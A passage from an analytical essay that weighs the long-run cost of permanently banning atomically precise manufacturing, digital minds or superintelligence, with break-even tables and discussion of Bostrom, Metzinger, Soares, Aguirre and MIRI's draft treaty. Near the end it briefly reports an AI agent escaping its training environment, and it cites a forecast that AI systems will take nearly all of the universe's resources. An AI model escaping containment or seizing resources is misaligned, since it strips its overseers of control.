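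Keeping these substitutes would make a ban on APM harder to maintain. One of the two main routes to APM that Rintamaki describes starts with proteins that assemble themselves into molecular machines in a liquid. *Molecular Manufacturing* also reports an argument by Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix that the first tools able to position atoms easily could make better tools, which could make better ones still. A civilization with advanced protein engineering might therefore be only a few steps from the technology it had renounced. Inspectors would have to decide where permitted biochemistry ended and enforce that limit indefinitely.

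### Computing on ordinary chips

Energy sets the long-run limit on computing, so the number to compare is operations per joule. By NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre full of its Rubin AI chips can do 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.6 × 10^12 per joule. If a Dyson swarm supplied the Sun's whole output to such chips, they would do

3.8 × 10^26 × 1.6 × 10^12 ≈ 6 × 10^38 operations a second.

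Bostrom's estimate for a star with advanced nanotechnology is 10^42, about 1,600 times as much. If value is proportional to computation, the retained share is about 0.0006 and the break-even probability is 99.94 percent. If value depends on something else, such as the number of biological people, the retained share is close to 1.

But a permanent ban would give engineers millions of years to improve their chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum energy efficiency of ordinary chips. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. An operation on 4-bit numbers would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and each switch would take between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules. The wires would probably use more energy than the transistors. Drawing values at random from ranges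 like these, they found a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation needs about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, because the work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of digits.

| Chip | Operations per joule | Operations per second on all the Sun's power | Retained share, against 10^42 | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
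| Current, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^38 | 0.0006 | 99.94% |
| Current, 4-bit | 1.4 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^39 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| Best possible, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^41 | 0.11 | 89% |
| Best possible, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^42 | 1 | 0 |

The last row exceeds 10^42, so on this comparison we would lose nothing from the ban. The 4-bit rows are probably the better guide for digital minds, since Ho and colleagues note that 4 bits is in line with estimates of the precision of operations in the brain. The ceiling could easily be five times too high or too low. Still, Bostrom assumed nanotechnology to reach 10^42, and it now looks as though very good ordinary chips might reach that figure without it.

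The human brain, which evolved without APM, supports this conclusion. It runs on about 20 watts and, by Bostrom's estimate, does up to 10^17 operations a second, or up to 5 × 10^15 per joule. Bostrom's estimate may well be too high, but if so, a digital mind would also need fewer operations.

But APM might do much better than 10^42, and the retained share r compares a ban with the best future APM would allow. Drexler's 10^16 instructions per joule would give about 4 × 10^42 a second on the Sun's power, which lowers r in the last row to about 0.5. His logic gates would each release less than 10^-21 joules of heat, below the physical minimum of about 3 × 10^-21 joules for erasing one bit at room temperature. A gate can do this only if its logic is reversible, meaning it rarely erases information. Reversible computers have no known lower limit on energy per operation. If APM allowed 10^19 operations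 per joule while ordinary chips stayed at their ceiling, r would fall to 0.0005, lower than in the first row.

Ho and colleagues excluded reversible designs, carbon nanotube wires and optical connections from their estimate. Engineers might develop any of these without APM. So the size of the permanent loss depends mainly on whether reversible computing needs atomic precision, and nobody knows that yet.

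APM's other advantages in computing matter less. Drexler's gates would be about 2 nanometres across, whereas the transistors in a leading AI chip of 2023 are about 100 nanometres apart, but outer space has plenty of room for larger computers. Weight is a more serious limit. If ordinary hardware weighs 10 grams per watt it uses, hardware for the Sun's full output would weigh 3.8 × 10^24 kilograms, more than ten times the mass of Mercury. Builders could take Venus apart instead, which would use about five days of the Sun's energy, so the extra weight would cause a delay rather than a permanent loss.

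### Robots that build robots

Automated factories could replace APM as a source of rapid industrial growth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He started from government tables that record what 402 American industries buy from one another. He then used a method by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together if they reinvest everything they make. He found that the economy would double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

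These figures assume the production methods of 2017, with robots in place of workers. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, from Binder's longer series, adapts the methods to cheap robot labour and gets doubling times of four to eight months. For example, a steel mill of 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery for each tonne of steel, so an economy with cheap robots would do better copying the older mill. One reader suggested shrinking everything as well. Many machines work about five times as fast when built at a fifth of the size, and the reader calculated that an economy of such machines could double in five weeks.

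The energy supply has to double too. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, it needs at least ten days to generate the energy for another panel. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* describes a thin plastic solar film designed to last only a year. A grid of these films, including the power lines, storage and factories that make it all, could double in ten days to a month. The same analysis finds that advanced nanotechnology might cut this to several days if the power were used locally. Drexler's figure of under three hours therefore seems to apply to factories with plentiful outside power, and APM's advantage in overall growth would be much smaller than the first table suggests.

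Growing from today's energy use to the Sun's full output takes 44 doublings. The table shows how many galaxies would move out of reach during that growth, at Ord's rate of loss.

| Doubling time | Based on | Time for 44 doublings | Galaxies lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | Nanotechnology using local power | 4 months | 1 in 14 billion |
| 2 weeks | Short-lived solar film | 1.7 years | 1 in 3 billion |
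| 6 months | Existing methods, adapted to robots | 22 years | 1 in 230 million |
| 1 year | Existing methods, unchanged | 44 years | 1 in 110 million |
| 25 years | Roughly today's pace | 1,100 years | 1 in 4.5 million |

Most of this growth lies far outside the range of the data. Solar film on all of Earth's land would supply about 6,000 trillion watts, only eight doublings above today's use, so the other 36 would have to happen in space. Materials could also run short. Covering the land would take over three times the world's known copper resources, and a reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. These obstacles could slow growth, but the doubling time would have to exceed a million years to put even 1 percent of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

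Biology could speed up the early stages. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, although they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. A reader of *The industrial explosion* proposed growing a large mass of organisms that breed as fast as fruit flies, then turning it into animal-like robots that would build ordinary factories. This is very speculative, whereas conventional robots already exist. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that pace, yearly output would pass a billion in about eight years, though human workers still make nearly all the parts.

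Slower growth is a bigger problem for enforcing the ban. If one country secretly built APM and doubled its industry every three days, it would be a thousand times larger within a month, while a rival that doubled every year would have grown by 6 percent. Automated factories also carry risks. Binder warns that governments which no longer need citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers may stop answering to them. A fair comparison has to count that risk against the ban, unless civilization would build the same factories anyway.

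The ban on APM would also lead to greater losses if civilization had already banned unattended replication, since a fully automated industry is a replicator in the broad sense. People would then have to keep working in the factories, and growth might continue at roughly its present pace. Even at that pace, civilization would lose only about one galaxy in 4.5 million.

### Factories that stay where they are

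A civilization could give up only the APM devices that might replicate out of control, as Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler proposed in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). In their plan, molecular manufacturing takes place in factories that cannot move, feed on natural materials or mutate. A factory can still make the parts for another factory, so capacity can grow exponentially. But each new factory does nothing until someone supplies it with power, prepared chemicals and instructions. Phoenix and Drexler would prohibit building anything that resembles a free-roaming replicator, since nobody needs one to get the benefits of molecular manufacturing.

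A design called exponential assembly uses some of the same safeguards. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains, tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces assemble more arms, doubling their number repeatedly until both surfaces are full. About 33 doublings would turn one arm into ten billion. Chip-making methods produce the parts and an outside computer directs every motion, so an arm that came loose could do nothing.

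Fixed factories would preserve every function of atomically precise manufacturing listed in the first table. The main loss is microscopic replicators for use in space. Larger replicators can replace these with almost no disadvantage if the rules allow them on lifeless worlds.

A factory able to make almost anything could also make the parts of a roaming replicator. Phoenix and Drexler admit this, but say that it would be very difficult and that people would have little reason to try. That is reassuring about companies and most governments, but much less so about the few people who want to cause as much destruction as possible. If ten million people owned factories, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of releasing a replicator, the chance of at least one release would be 1 percent a year, or 63 percent over a century. Defenders would also have factories and might prevent a release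 from becoming a catastrophe, but they would have to do so every time.

Weapons are a larger problem, as Phoenix and Drexler say. They expect weapons to be easier to build than replicators and to attract more investment, and they leave the danger to arms control. Drexler complained in 2004 that talk of grey goo had drawn attention away from serious issues such as strategic competition. Suppose APM carries a 5 percent risk of existential catastrophe, with 0.5 percentage points from runaway replicators and 4.5 from weapons. Fixed factories would remove at most the 0.5 points. Giving up APM altogether would then be better than keeping fixed factories only if r were above 0.955. If value is proportional to computation, other computers would have to come very close to the best that APM could offer for that to be true.

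Governments could reduce the remaining risk by limiting the number of factories. Because speed matters so little over cosmic time, a civilization could use a thousand guarded plants instead of ten million household machines. If each factory still had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a release each year, the total annual chance would fall from 1 percent to one in a million. But this would concentrate power dangerously, since whoever controlled those plants could arm themselves faster than everyone else.

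## A ban on digital minds

On Bostrom's 2003 figures, giving up digital minds would lose more value than giving up the machines that settle the stars. Each star could power computers for 10^25 minds (10^42 operations per second, divided by 10^17 per mind), or it could support 10^10 people. Since the number of stars is the same either way, a civilization that settled the whole supercluster without digital minds would keep one part in 10^15 of the value, and the break-even probability is 99.9999999999999 percent. This assumes that the ban covers only digital minds, so software that has no experiences could still run the probes and factories.

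Most of the factor of 10^15 comes from different assumptions about how much starlight is used. If a star like the Sun powers 10^25 digital minds, each gets 38 watts, about twice what a human brain runs on. Ten billion people using energy at today's rate would take less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's output. But a civilization without digital minds could surround its stars with habitats. If each resident needed 10 kilowatts of sunlight, mostly to grow food, the Sun could support about 4 × 10^22 people, which would raise r to 0.004 and lower the break-even probability to 99.6 percent.

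Matter might limit the population before light does. At 100 tonnes of habitat per person, that many people would need more material than all the Sun's planets contain. The four rocky planets alone could house about 10^20 people, which gives an r of 10^-5. At 10 grams of hardware per watt, a digital mind would need only about 400 grams.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives an even wider gap. It estimates that the reachable stars could support about 10^35 biological lives or at least 10^58 digital ones, which makes r 10^-23. The LessWrong post *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* reprints the reasoning from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The biological estimate assumes that one star in ten supports a billion people for a billion years. The digital estimate assumes that computers run for as long as the stars shine and use close to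 the least energy physics allows for erasing a bit, which permits roughly 10^47 operations per second per star. The same passage says that rotating habitats would add many orders of magnitude to the biological total, so 10^-23 is much too low for a civilization that made full use of its stars.

### How much computing a mind needs

The most direct way to make a digital mind would be whole brain emulation, copying a brain in enough detail that a computer model goes through the same internal steps as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. If a friend asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, the language model would probably make something up, while a true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

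Nobody is close to emulating a person. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, but no method can yet record individual pulses from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron, for a tiny worm, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that rate, mapping the roughly 10^11 neurons in a human brain would cost about $10 trillion.

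It is also unclear how much detail an emulation needs. In a 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing required at several levels of detail. The table uses their figures for a star that supports 10^42 operations per second. One column compares the number of digital minds with Bostrom's 10^10 people per star, and the other compares it with the number of people all the star's light could supply at 10 kilowatts each.

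| What the emulation models | Operations per second | r, with 10^10 people per star | r, with people using all the starlight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 10^-17 | 0.00004 |
| (Bostrom's 2003 figure) | 10^17 | 10^-15 | 0.004 |
| Single neurons and their pulses | 10^18 | 10^-14 | 0.04 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 10^-10 | 1 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 10^-6 | 1 |
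| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 1 | 1 |

The last column reaches 1 when a mind needs about 3 × 10^19 operations per second. Beyond that, the same starlight would support more biological lives than digital ones, so a ban would not reduce the population. Better computers would raise this threshold. At 10^47 operations per second per star, r in the row for electrical activity within neurons would fall from 1 to 0.004.

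The lower rows are probably too pessimistic about computers. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith 2020) considers it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to do any task the brain can do, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 are necessary. Carlsmith stresses that the science is far from settled. His estimate also covers only the brain's ability to perform tasks. A conscious emulation could need far more computing power if experience depends on chemical details that don't affect performance.

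### Whether value grows with numbers

An r of 10^-15 also assumes that twice as many minds make the future twice as valuable. If value grew only with the square root of the population, r would be about 3 × 10^-8, which hardly changes the decision. If value grew with the logarithm of the population, Bostrom's 10^23 people would be worth 23/38 as much as his 10^38 digital minds, and the break-even probability would drop to about 39 percent. The break-even probability would be about 50 percent if half the value of the best future lay in things that don't depend on population size, such as knowledge or great art.

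Counting only the number of minds could also understate the loss. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom describe possible "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. If each digital mind were a thousand times better off than a person, r would fall by another factor of a thousand, from 0.004 to 0.000004 in the case where people use all the starlight.

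A commenter on the LessWrong post doubts that anyone can count digital minds this way, because they might be copyable and nearly immortal, or live in swarms where no individual has a clear identity. If a million identical copies having the same thoughts count as one life, the total could be far below 10^38. This is a good reason to distrust the exponent but a weaker reason to think the loss is small, since a civilization that valued variety could make its digital minds different from one another.

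### If computers cannot have experiences

If digital minds feel nothing, they add nothing to the number of lives worth living, and r is 1. Uncertainty about this changes r less than one might expect. Let b be the value of the best future with only biological people, as a share of the best future with conscious digital minds, and let q be the chance that digital minds can be conscious. If people would find out the truth and use the stars for biological people when digital minds turned out to feel nothing, then

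r = b / (q + (1 − q)b).

| Chance that digital minds can be conscious | r, if b is 10^-15 | r, if b is 0.004 | Break-even probability, if b is 0.004 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10^-15 | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| 25% | 4 × 10^-15 | 0.016 | 98.4% |
| 1% | 10^-13 | 0.29 | 71% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When b is 10^-15, even a 99 percent chance that digital minds feel nothing matters far less than a 1 percent chance of a full substitute would. The doubt about consciousness makes the possible gain only 100 times smaller, which still leaves 10^13 times as many lives in expectation as under a ban. Such doubts matter much more if living people can make good use of starlight.

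Doubts about whether digital minds feel anything matter even more if they are never resolved. A civilization might fill its star systems with machines that claim to be happy but feel nothing, leaving no room for people. Developing digital minds is then better than a ban only if q(1 − p) is greater than b. With b at 0.004 and q at 1 percent, the break-even probability falls to 60 percent. If q is below 0.4 percent, the ban is better even if the technology carries no other risk.

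Expert opinion doesn't support a q that low. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas 2025) surveys the main positions, including computational functionalism, the view that a system is conscious if it carries out the right kind of computation. Many philosophers accept this view. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested a chance of 25 percent or more that successors to today's language models would be conscious within a decade. Someone who agrees should put q above 25 percent, because q covers every computer anyone could ever build.

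On the other side, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living things can be conscious, which would make r equal to 1. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks consciousness may depend on large-scale patterns of electrical activity, which arise from the brain's chemistry and which ordinary computer hardware can't readily reproduce. If he is right, banning minds on ordinary computers would lose nothing, but a wider ban on artificial minds might lose a great deal, because someone could build hardware that reproduces those patterns.

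### Metzinger's moratorium

The best-known proposal is for a temporary ban. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he argues that evolution has already filled the Earth with suffering, and that conscious machines could cause a second "suffering explosion". Nobody can calculate this risk without a good theory of consciousness or suffering, and he thinks it is wrong to take it because the harm might be enormous and irreversible. He also holds that preventing suffering matters more than adding happiness.

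*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a review of the field, links the concern to the prospect of mass-producing artificial agents. If one in a thousand of Bostrom's 10^38 digital minds suffered, there would be a trillion times as many sufferers as people in his entire biological future. Someone who thinks that one life of suffering outweighs a thousand good ones would then prefer the ban.

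Companies might also have a reason to build machines that suffer. Metzinger suggests that suffering a system can't switch off could make it learn faster. He adds that such machines might come to assert their own dignity and exclude humans from their moral community, which would make their suffering dangerous to people too.

Metzinger does not think every conscious system must suffer. He lists four necessary conditions:

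- The system is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself.
- Some of its states are ones it wants to end.
- It experiences those states as simply real and its own, without being able to recognize them as representations and step back from them.

Blocking any one of these would prevent suffering. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (Agarwal and Edelman, 2020) proposes a system, so far untested, that identifies only with awareness itself. It would still register and avoid damage, but would not experience it as happening to a self.

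If digital minds could be designed without the ability to suffer, a civilization could ban only the minds that can suffer. If the safe designs needed twice as much computing per mind, half as many minds could exist, and r for this narrower ban would be 0.5, far above the 10^-15 for a complete one. This assumes that their lives would be just as good, which is doubtful, because a mind with no sense of self might also lack friendship, ambition and pride in its work.

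#### The cost of waiting until 2050

A moratorium from the publication of Metzinger's paper until 2050 would last 29 years. On Bostrom's figures, a delay that long would lose about 3 × 10^37 digital lives, but at Ord's rate it would make only one in 170 million of the reachable galaxies unreachable. The moratorium would be worth that loss if it raised the chance of a good outcome by even a millionth of a percentage point. The real delay could also be shorter, because human brain emulation may not be ready by 2050 even without a moratorium.

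The greater danger is that the ban becomes permanent. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes it as lasting until at least 2050, but Metzinger allows for it to be repealed earlier or extended, depending on what research finds. If r is close to zero, the expected loss from even a 1 percent chance of a permanent ban would be more than a million times the loss from the delay. To be worthwhile, the ban would then need to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point.

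The ban could slow the research needed to lift it. Metzinger wants governments to fund work on consciousness and suffering in the meantime, but Butlin and Lappas think substantial progress probably requires building experimental systems. Metzinger admits that the research he calls for might produce the first artificial suffering. If scientists can't learn what makes a machine suffer without risking building one that does, they may know little more in 2050 than they do now, and the case for extending the ban would be as strong as the original case for it.

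Governments under pressure from industry are more likely to end a moratorium early than to let it become permanent by accident. Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, reports that the group removed mentions of artificial suffering from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought discussing such risks would hurt their marketing.

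#### Research under conditions

Butlin and Lappas reject the moratorium because they expect research to reduce suffering. If scientists knew what consciousness requires, companies could build useful systems that lack it, and could catch mistakes by testing systems during training. Stopping the research wouldn't remove the danger, because companies might create conscious systems by accident while trying to make them more capable. The designers of an AI system called Perceiver, for example, unintentionally gave it some features of a global workspace, a mechanism that proponents of one leading theory identify with consciousness.

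They would instead let organizations build conscious systems only when doing so would contribute significantly to understanding or preventing harm, with safeguards against suffering. Organizations would develop these systems in small steps and consult outside experts on whether to continue. Researchers would share their findings but withhold details that irresponsible people could use. Large-scale use of systems likely to be conscious would almost never be acceptable for now. These rules would delay Bostrom's enormous populations about as much as a moratorium would, but would give researchers a better chance of learning when to end the delay. However, the rules are voluntary, so the least careful companies can ignore them.

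Krzanowski (2024) raises a different objection in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*. He thinks Metzinger makes a category mistake, like saying that the number two is blue, and has no grounds for applying what we know about living creatures to machines that exist only in the imagination. But Metzinger's argument requires only that such machines could suffer, and people often take precautions against things that don't exist yet. If machine consciousness were a category mistake, a ban would prevent neither suffering nor good lives.

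The scope of the moratorium depends on the words "knowingly risks". Anyone who accepts Chalmers's 25 percent estimate knows that making language models more capable risks making them conscious. On a strict reading, the moratorium would therefore forbid most work on advanced AI, including work by companies with no interest in consciousness. If it became permanent, civilization would also lose whatever these systems could have invented or built, whether or not they were conscious.

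## A permanent ban on superintelligence

Superintelligence might invent every other technology a civilization needs, so giving it up could sacrifice more value than giving up any one of them. It could design self-replicating probes, work out atomically precise manufacturing and discover which digital minds can suffer. People might do all of this without it, more slowly, with help from weaker AI systems. The share of long-run value that a civilization would keep under a permanent ban depends on what people could never do without superintelligence, however long they had.

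### Bans that are meant to end

Few advocates of a ban want it to last forever. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, launched the best-known proposal, the Statement on Superintelligence, in October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives its full text. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build and control it safely, and until the public strongly supports building it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Some other signatories sound less interested in ever lifting the prohibition. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry calls it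 "a frontier too far".

Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty has no end date, as Bostrom noted, but their *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", which suggests that conditions could change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, has also published a model agreement between the United States and China. Its *Summary* of that agreement says it aims to gain "breathing room" for research into how to design superhuman minds safely. The parties would review the agreement every three years, and any of them could withdraw with 12 months' notice.

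Leaving would be harder than that sounds. During the 12 months, the other parties could act to ensure that the departing state lacked the means to build superintelligence, and that state would have to cooperate. Afterwards they could impose sanctions on it or, as a last resort, attack its facilities. Changing the agreement would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the ban in place indefinitely. These rules make sense if one violation could kill everyone, but they also make a ban meant to be temporary more likely to become permanent.

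In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. In the terms used here, they believe that the retained share r is larger than c, the share of value that would survive a loss of control. It is easier to believe this than to believe that r is large, because c could be very small. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that AI systems will let humanity survive but keep almost all of the universe's resources for themselves. If they left humanity one of the roughly 4 billion galaxies it could reach, c would be about 2.5 × 10^-10.

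Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, rather than stop developing it, and to loosen those limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not.

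A limit on AI relative to human ability could sacrifice very little even if it lasted forever. If human ability rose by 1 percent a century and AI could never be more than ten times as capable as people, the limit after 100,000 years would be about 21,000 times as high as at the start. By then, at Ord's rate of loss, only one reachable galaxy in 50,000 would have moved out of reach. Nobody knows how to measure ability on such a scale, but a limit that rises with human ability is much closer to a delay than to relinquishment.

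Delay does little harm unless something else destroys civilization during the wait. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a world able to enforce a pause on AI could probably control its other man-made dangers too. This is only partly convincing, because a pause on AI can work by controlling the few companies that make advanced chips, and engineered pandemics have no such bottleneck.

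A temporary ban on superintelligence could be a mistake if it were likely enough to become permanent. Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, a ban would eventually reduce that risk to 10 percent, and r is 0.03. If other dangers are small, the ban is the better choice unless it has more than a 46 percent chance of never ending.

### Soares's case against never

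Soares, who wants a ban now, argued in 2022 that a permanent one would be a catastrophe. He ranked four futures from best to worst: people build superintelligence that shares their values, people never build it, a randomly chosen alien species runs the future, and people build superintelligence that does not share their values, which is the outcome he expects by default. He thought the drop in value was large at each step.

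His first reason was competition. He put the odds at 4 to 1 that a humanity without superintelligence would eventually be overpowered by aliens or by an AI that aliens had built. His second was that working out what the future should look like is hard, and human brains, which can hold fewer than ten things in working memory, are poorly equipped for it. He wrote that more intelligence can make the difference between finding a solution quickly and "never finding it at all". He guessed that giving up superintelligence for good would make the future orders of magnitude worse.

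Soares also gave rough odds for how such a future would turn out. The table converts them to percentages.

| Outcome | What it means | With aliens possible | If no aliens intervene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 1 (3%) | 10 (14%) |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid human civilizations | 5 (15%) | 50 (68%) |
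| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with fairly happy lives like those of 2022 | 7 (21%) | 2 (3%) |
| Conscious "meh" | No worse than an empty universe, with a lot of experience in it | 5 (15%) | 5 (7%) |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no experience | 14 (42%) | 5 (7%) |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1 (3%) | 1 (1%) |

He gave almost no weight to a strong dystopia, a future about as bad as physics allows. He called all these numbers off-the-cuff and unstable, so they are useful mainly for checking whether his view is consistent.

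It does so only loosely. Soares's 3 percent chance of keeping at least 95 percent of the value makes r at least 0.029, even if every other outcome is worth nothing, so the break-even probability is at most about 97 percent. If there are no aliens, r is at least 0.13 and the break-even probability is at most 87 percent. An expected loss of "orders of magnitude" would require an r of 0.01 or less, but by these odds the best future with superintelligence is at most 35 times as good as the expected future without it, or eight times if there are no aliens.

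The limits are even lower if a weak utopia is worth much. Weak utopias range from splendid human civilizations to futures 95 percent as good as the best possible one, and Soares doesn't say where in this range he expects the outcome to fall.

| Average value of a weak utopia, as a share of the best future | Break-even probability, with aliens possible | Break-even probability, if no aliens intervene |
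| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 97% | 87% |
| 10% | 96% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 53% |

Soares might reply that he was describing a typical outcome, not an average. With aliens possible, the middle outcome in his list is the conscious "meh", which could easily be worth a thousandth of the best future or less. But a choice between gambles depends on the average, and a small chance of an excellent outcome raises the average a great deal. The dystopias could lower it. If a weak dystopia were as bad as a strong utopia is good, the two would cancel out in the first set of odds, and r could be close to zero, though Soares seems to expect milder dystopias.

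Soares's odds also assume that humans never develop advanced AI or greatly enhance their own intelligence. He asks the reader to imagine that someone running a simulation keeps preventing it, because he would otherwise assume that humanity had fallen under a permanent dictatorship opposed to changing human nature. His estimate is too pessimistic about a ban on superintelligence in one respect, since such a ban could allow enhancement and weaker AI. It is also too optimistic, because a real ban needs enforcers and his scenario leaves them out.

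Soares can still consistently support a ban. If building superintelligence with present methods is 99 percent likely to end in catastrophe, building it now is worth 0.01 of the best future, and by his odds even a permanent ban is worth about three times as much. His objection to a permanent ban is a reason to try again when people know more.

### Whether aliens would win

Drawing on work by the economist Robin Hanson, Soares treats humanity's seemingly early appearance, perhaps within a billion years of when life first became possible, as weak to moderate evidence that aliens are common. If intelligent life is very rare, humans could have evolved at almost any time when the chemistry allowed it. If it is common, expanding civilizations will take over most of space, so any new species has to appear before they arrive. Soares expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light years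 away, or they would have reached Earth already.

This evidence doesn't easily support odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance, that humanity would be overpowered. That outcome requires humanity to meet expanding aliens and then lose to them. If losing were certain, the chance of meeting them would have to be 80 percent. If humanity had a one-in-ten chance of resisting them successfully, the chance of meeting them would have to be 89 percent. Someone who began with even odds that aliens are common, and raised them modestly because humans are early, would not reach even 80 percent.

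Losing is also less certain than Soares suggests, because the distances give people so much time. If the nearest aliens are 500 million light years away and both sides expand at almost the speed of light, they will meet after about 250 million years. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a civilization with superintelligence reaches the limits of technology long before it finishes spreading, so neither side will have better technology when they meet. Humanity might also reach those limits without superintelligence. If human scientists needed a million years to learn what a superintelligence could learn in ten, they would still finish with more than 99 percent of the 250 million years left.

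Equal technology may not be enough to defend against an alien superintelligence, which could plan better, spot weaknesses in human defences and perhaps persuade people to surrender. Soares thinks mature civilizations would usually trade instead of fighting, because neither could easily destroy a rival that held many galaxies, but he is talking about humans who have superintelligence on their side. Slower minds might still hold a border if defence were far easier than attack, but nobody can say with much confidence whether it would be, because that depends on military technology at the limits of physics.

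Slower expansion could lose humanity territory to aliens even without a fight. Suppose aliens spread at nearly the speed of light while a ban on autonomous machines limited people to crewed ships at half that speed. The two would meet a third of the way to the aliens' home instead of halfway, leaving humanity with about 30 percent of the space it could otherwise have claimed. Starting late would matter much less. A delay of 1,000 years would bring a border 250 million light years away 500 light years closer, losing about six parts in a million of the space. This is 30 times Ord's rate of loss, but still a tiny sacrifice for even a slightly better chance of avoiding catastrophe.

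The aliens matter less to the decision than their prominence in the argument suggests. If a weak utopia is worth 10 percent of the best future, and whatever the aliens might do with the galaxies is worth nothing, then reducing the chance of being overpowered from 80 percent to 20 percent lowers the break-even probability from 96 percent to 84 percent. Most of the remaining loss depends on Soares's other claim, that unaided human minds would make poor use of what they kept.

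### Tools in place of superintelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that safer AI systems could create the beneficial technologies people hope for from superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes the most dangerous systems as those that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Aguirre calls systems with only one of these traits, or perhaps two, Tool AI, and thinks they can be safe enough with proper controls. Such a program might be brilliant at predicting how proteins fold but useless for anything else, or it might know a little about everything and act only when asked.

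To keep AI from crossing the line, governments would cap the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI systems. They would hold developers strictly liable for harm done by systems with all three properties, and require the strongest safety guarantees for the most capable ones. Aguirre does not want the line to be permanent. He allows that humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful systems, once it has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely.

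Events since then support part of his case. Altman and Brockman write that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping find treatments for diseases. Axios (2026) reported that Altman told customers in September 2026 that he expected OpenAI's Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters". AI can therefore contribute to discovery well before it far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

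But these are general-purpose models that increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves, so they are weak evidence for narrow tools. They can also already cause trouble. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. Aguirre's caps would probably rule out some of the systems now making the discoveries. MIRI's model agreement is stricter. It would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 computing operations, less than a tenth of what went into GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Its supervisors could approve exceptions, such as narrow medical systems.

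#### This century and the far future

The benefits Aguirre lists in medicine, science, education and democratic government would matter greatly to people over the next hundred years, and tools may well provide most of them. Whether tools could also provide most of the value of the reachable universe is a separate question, and a harder one because of the distances involved.

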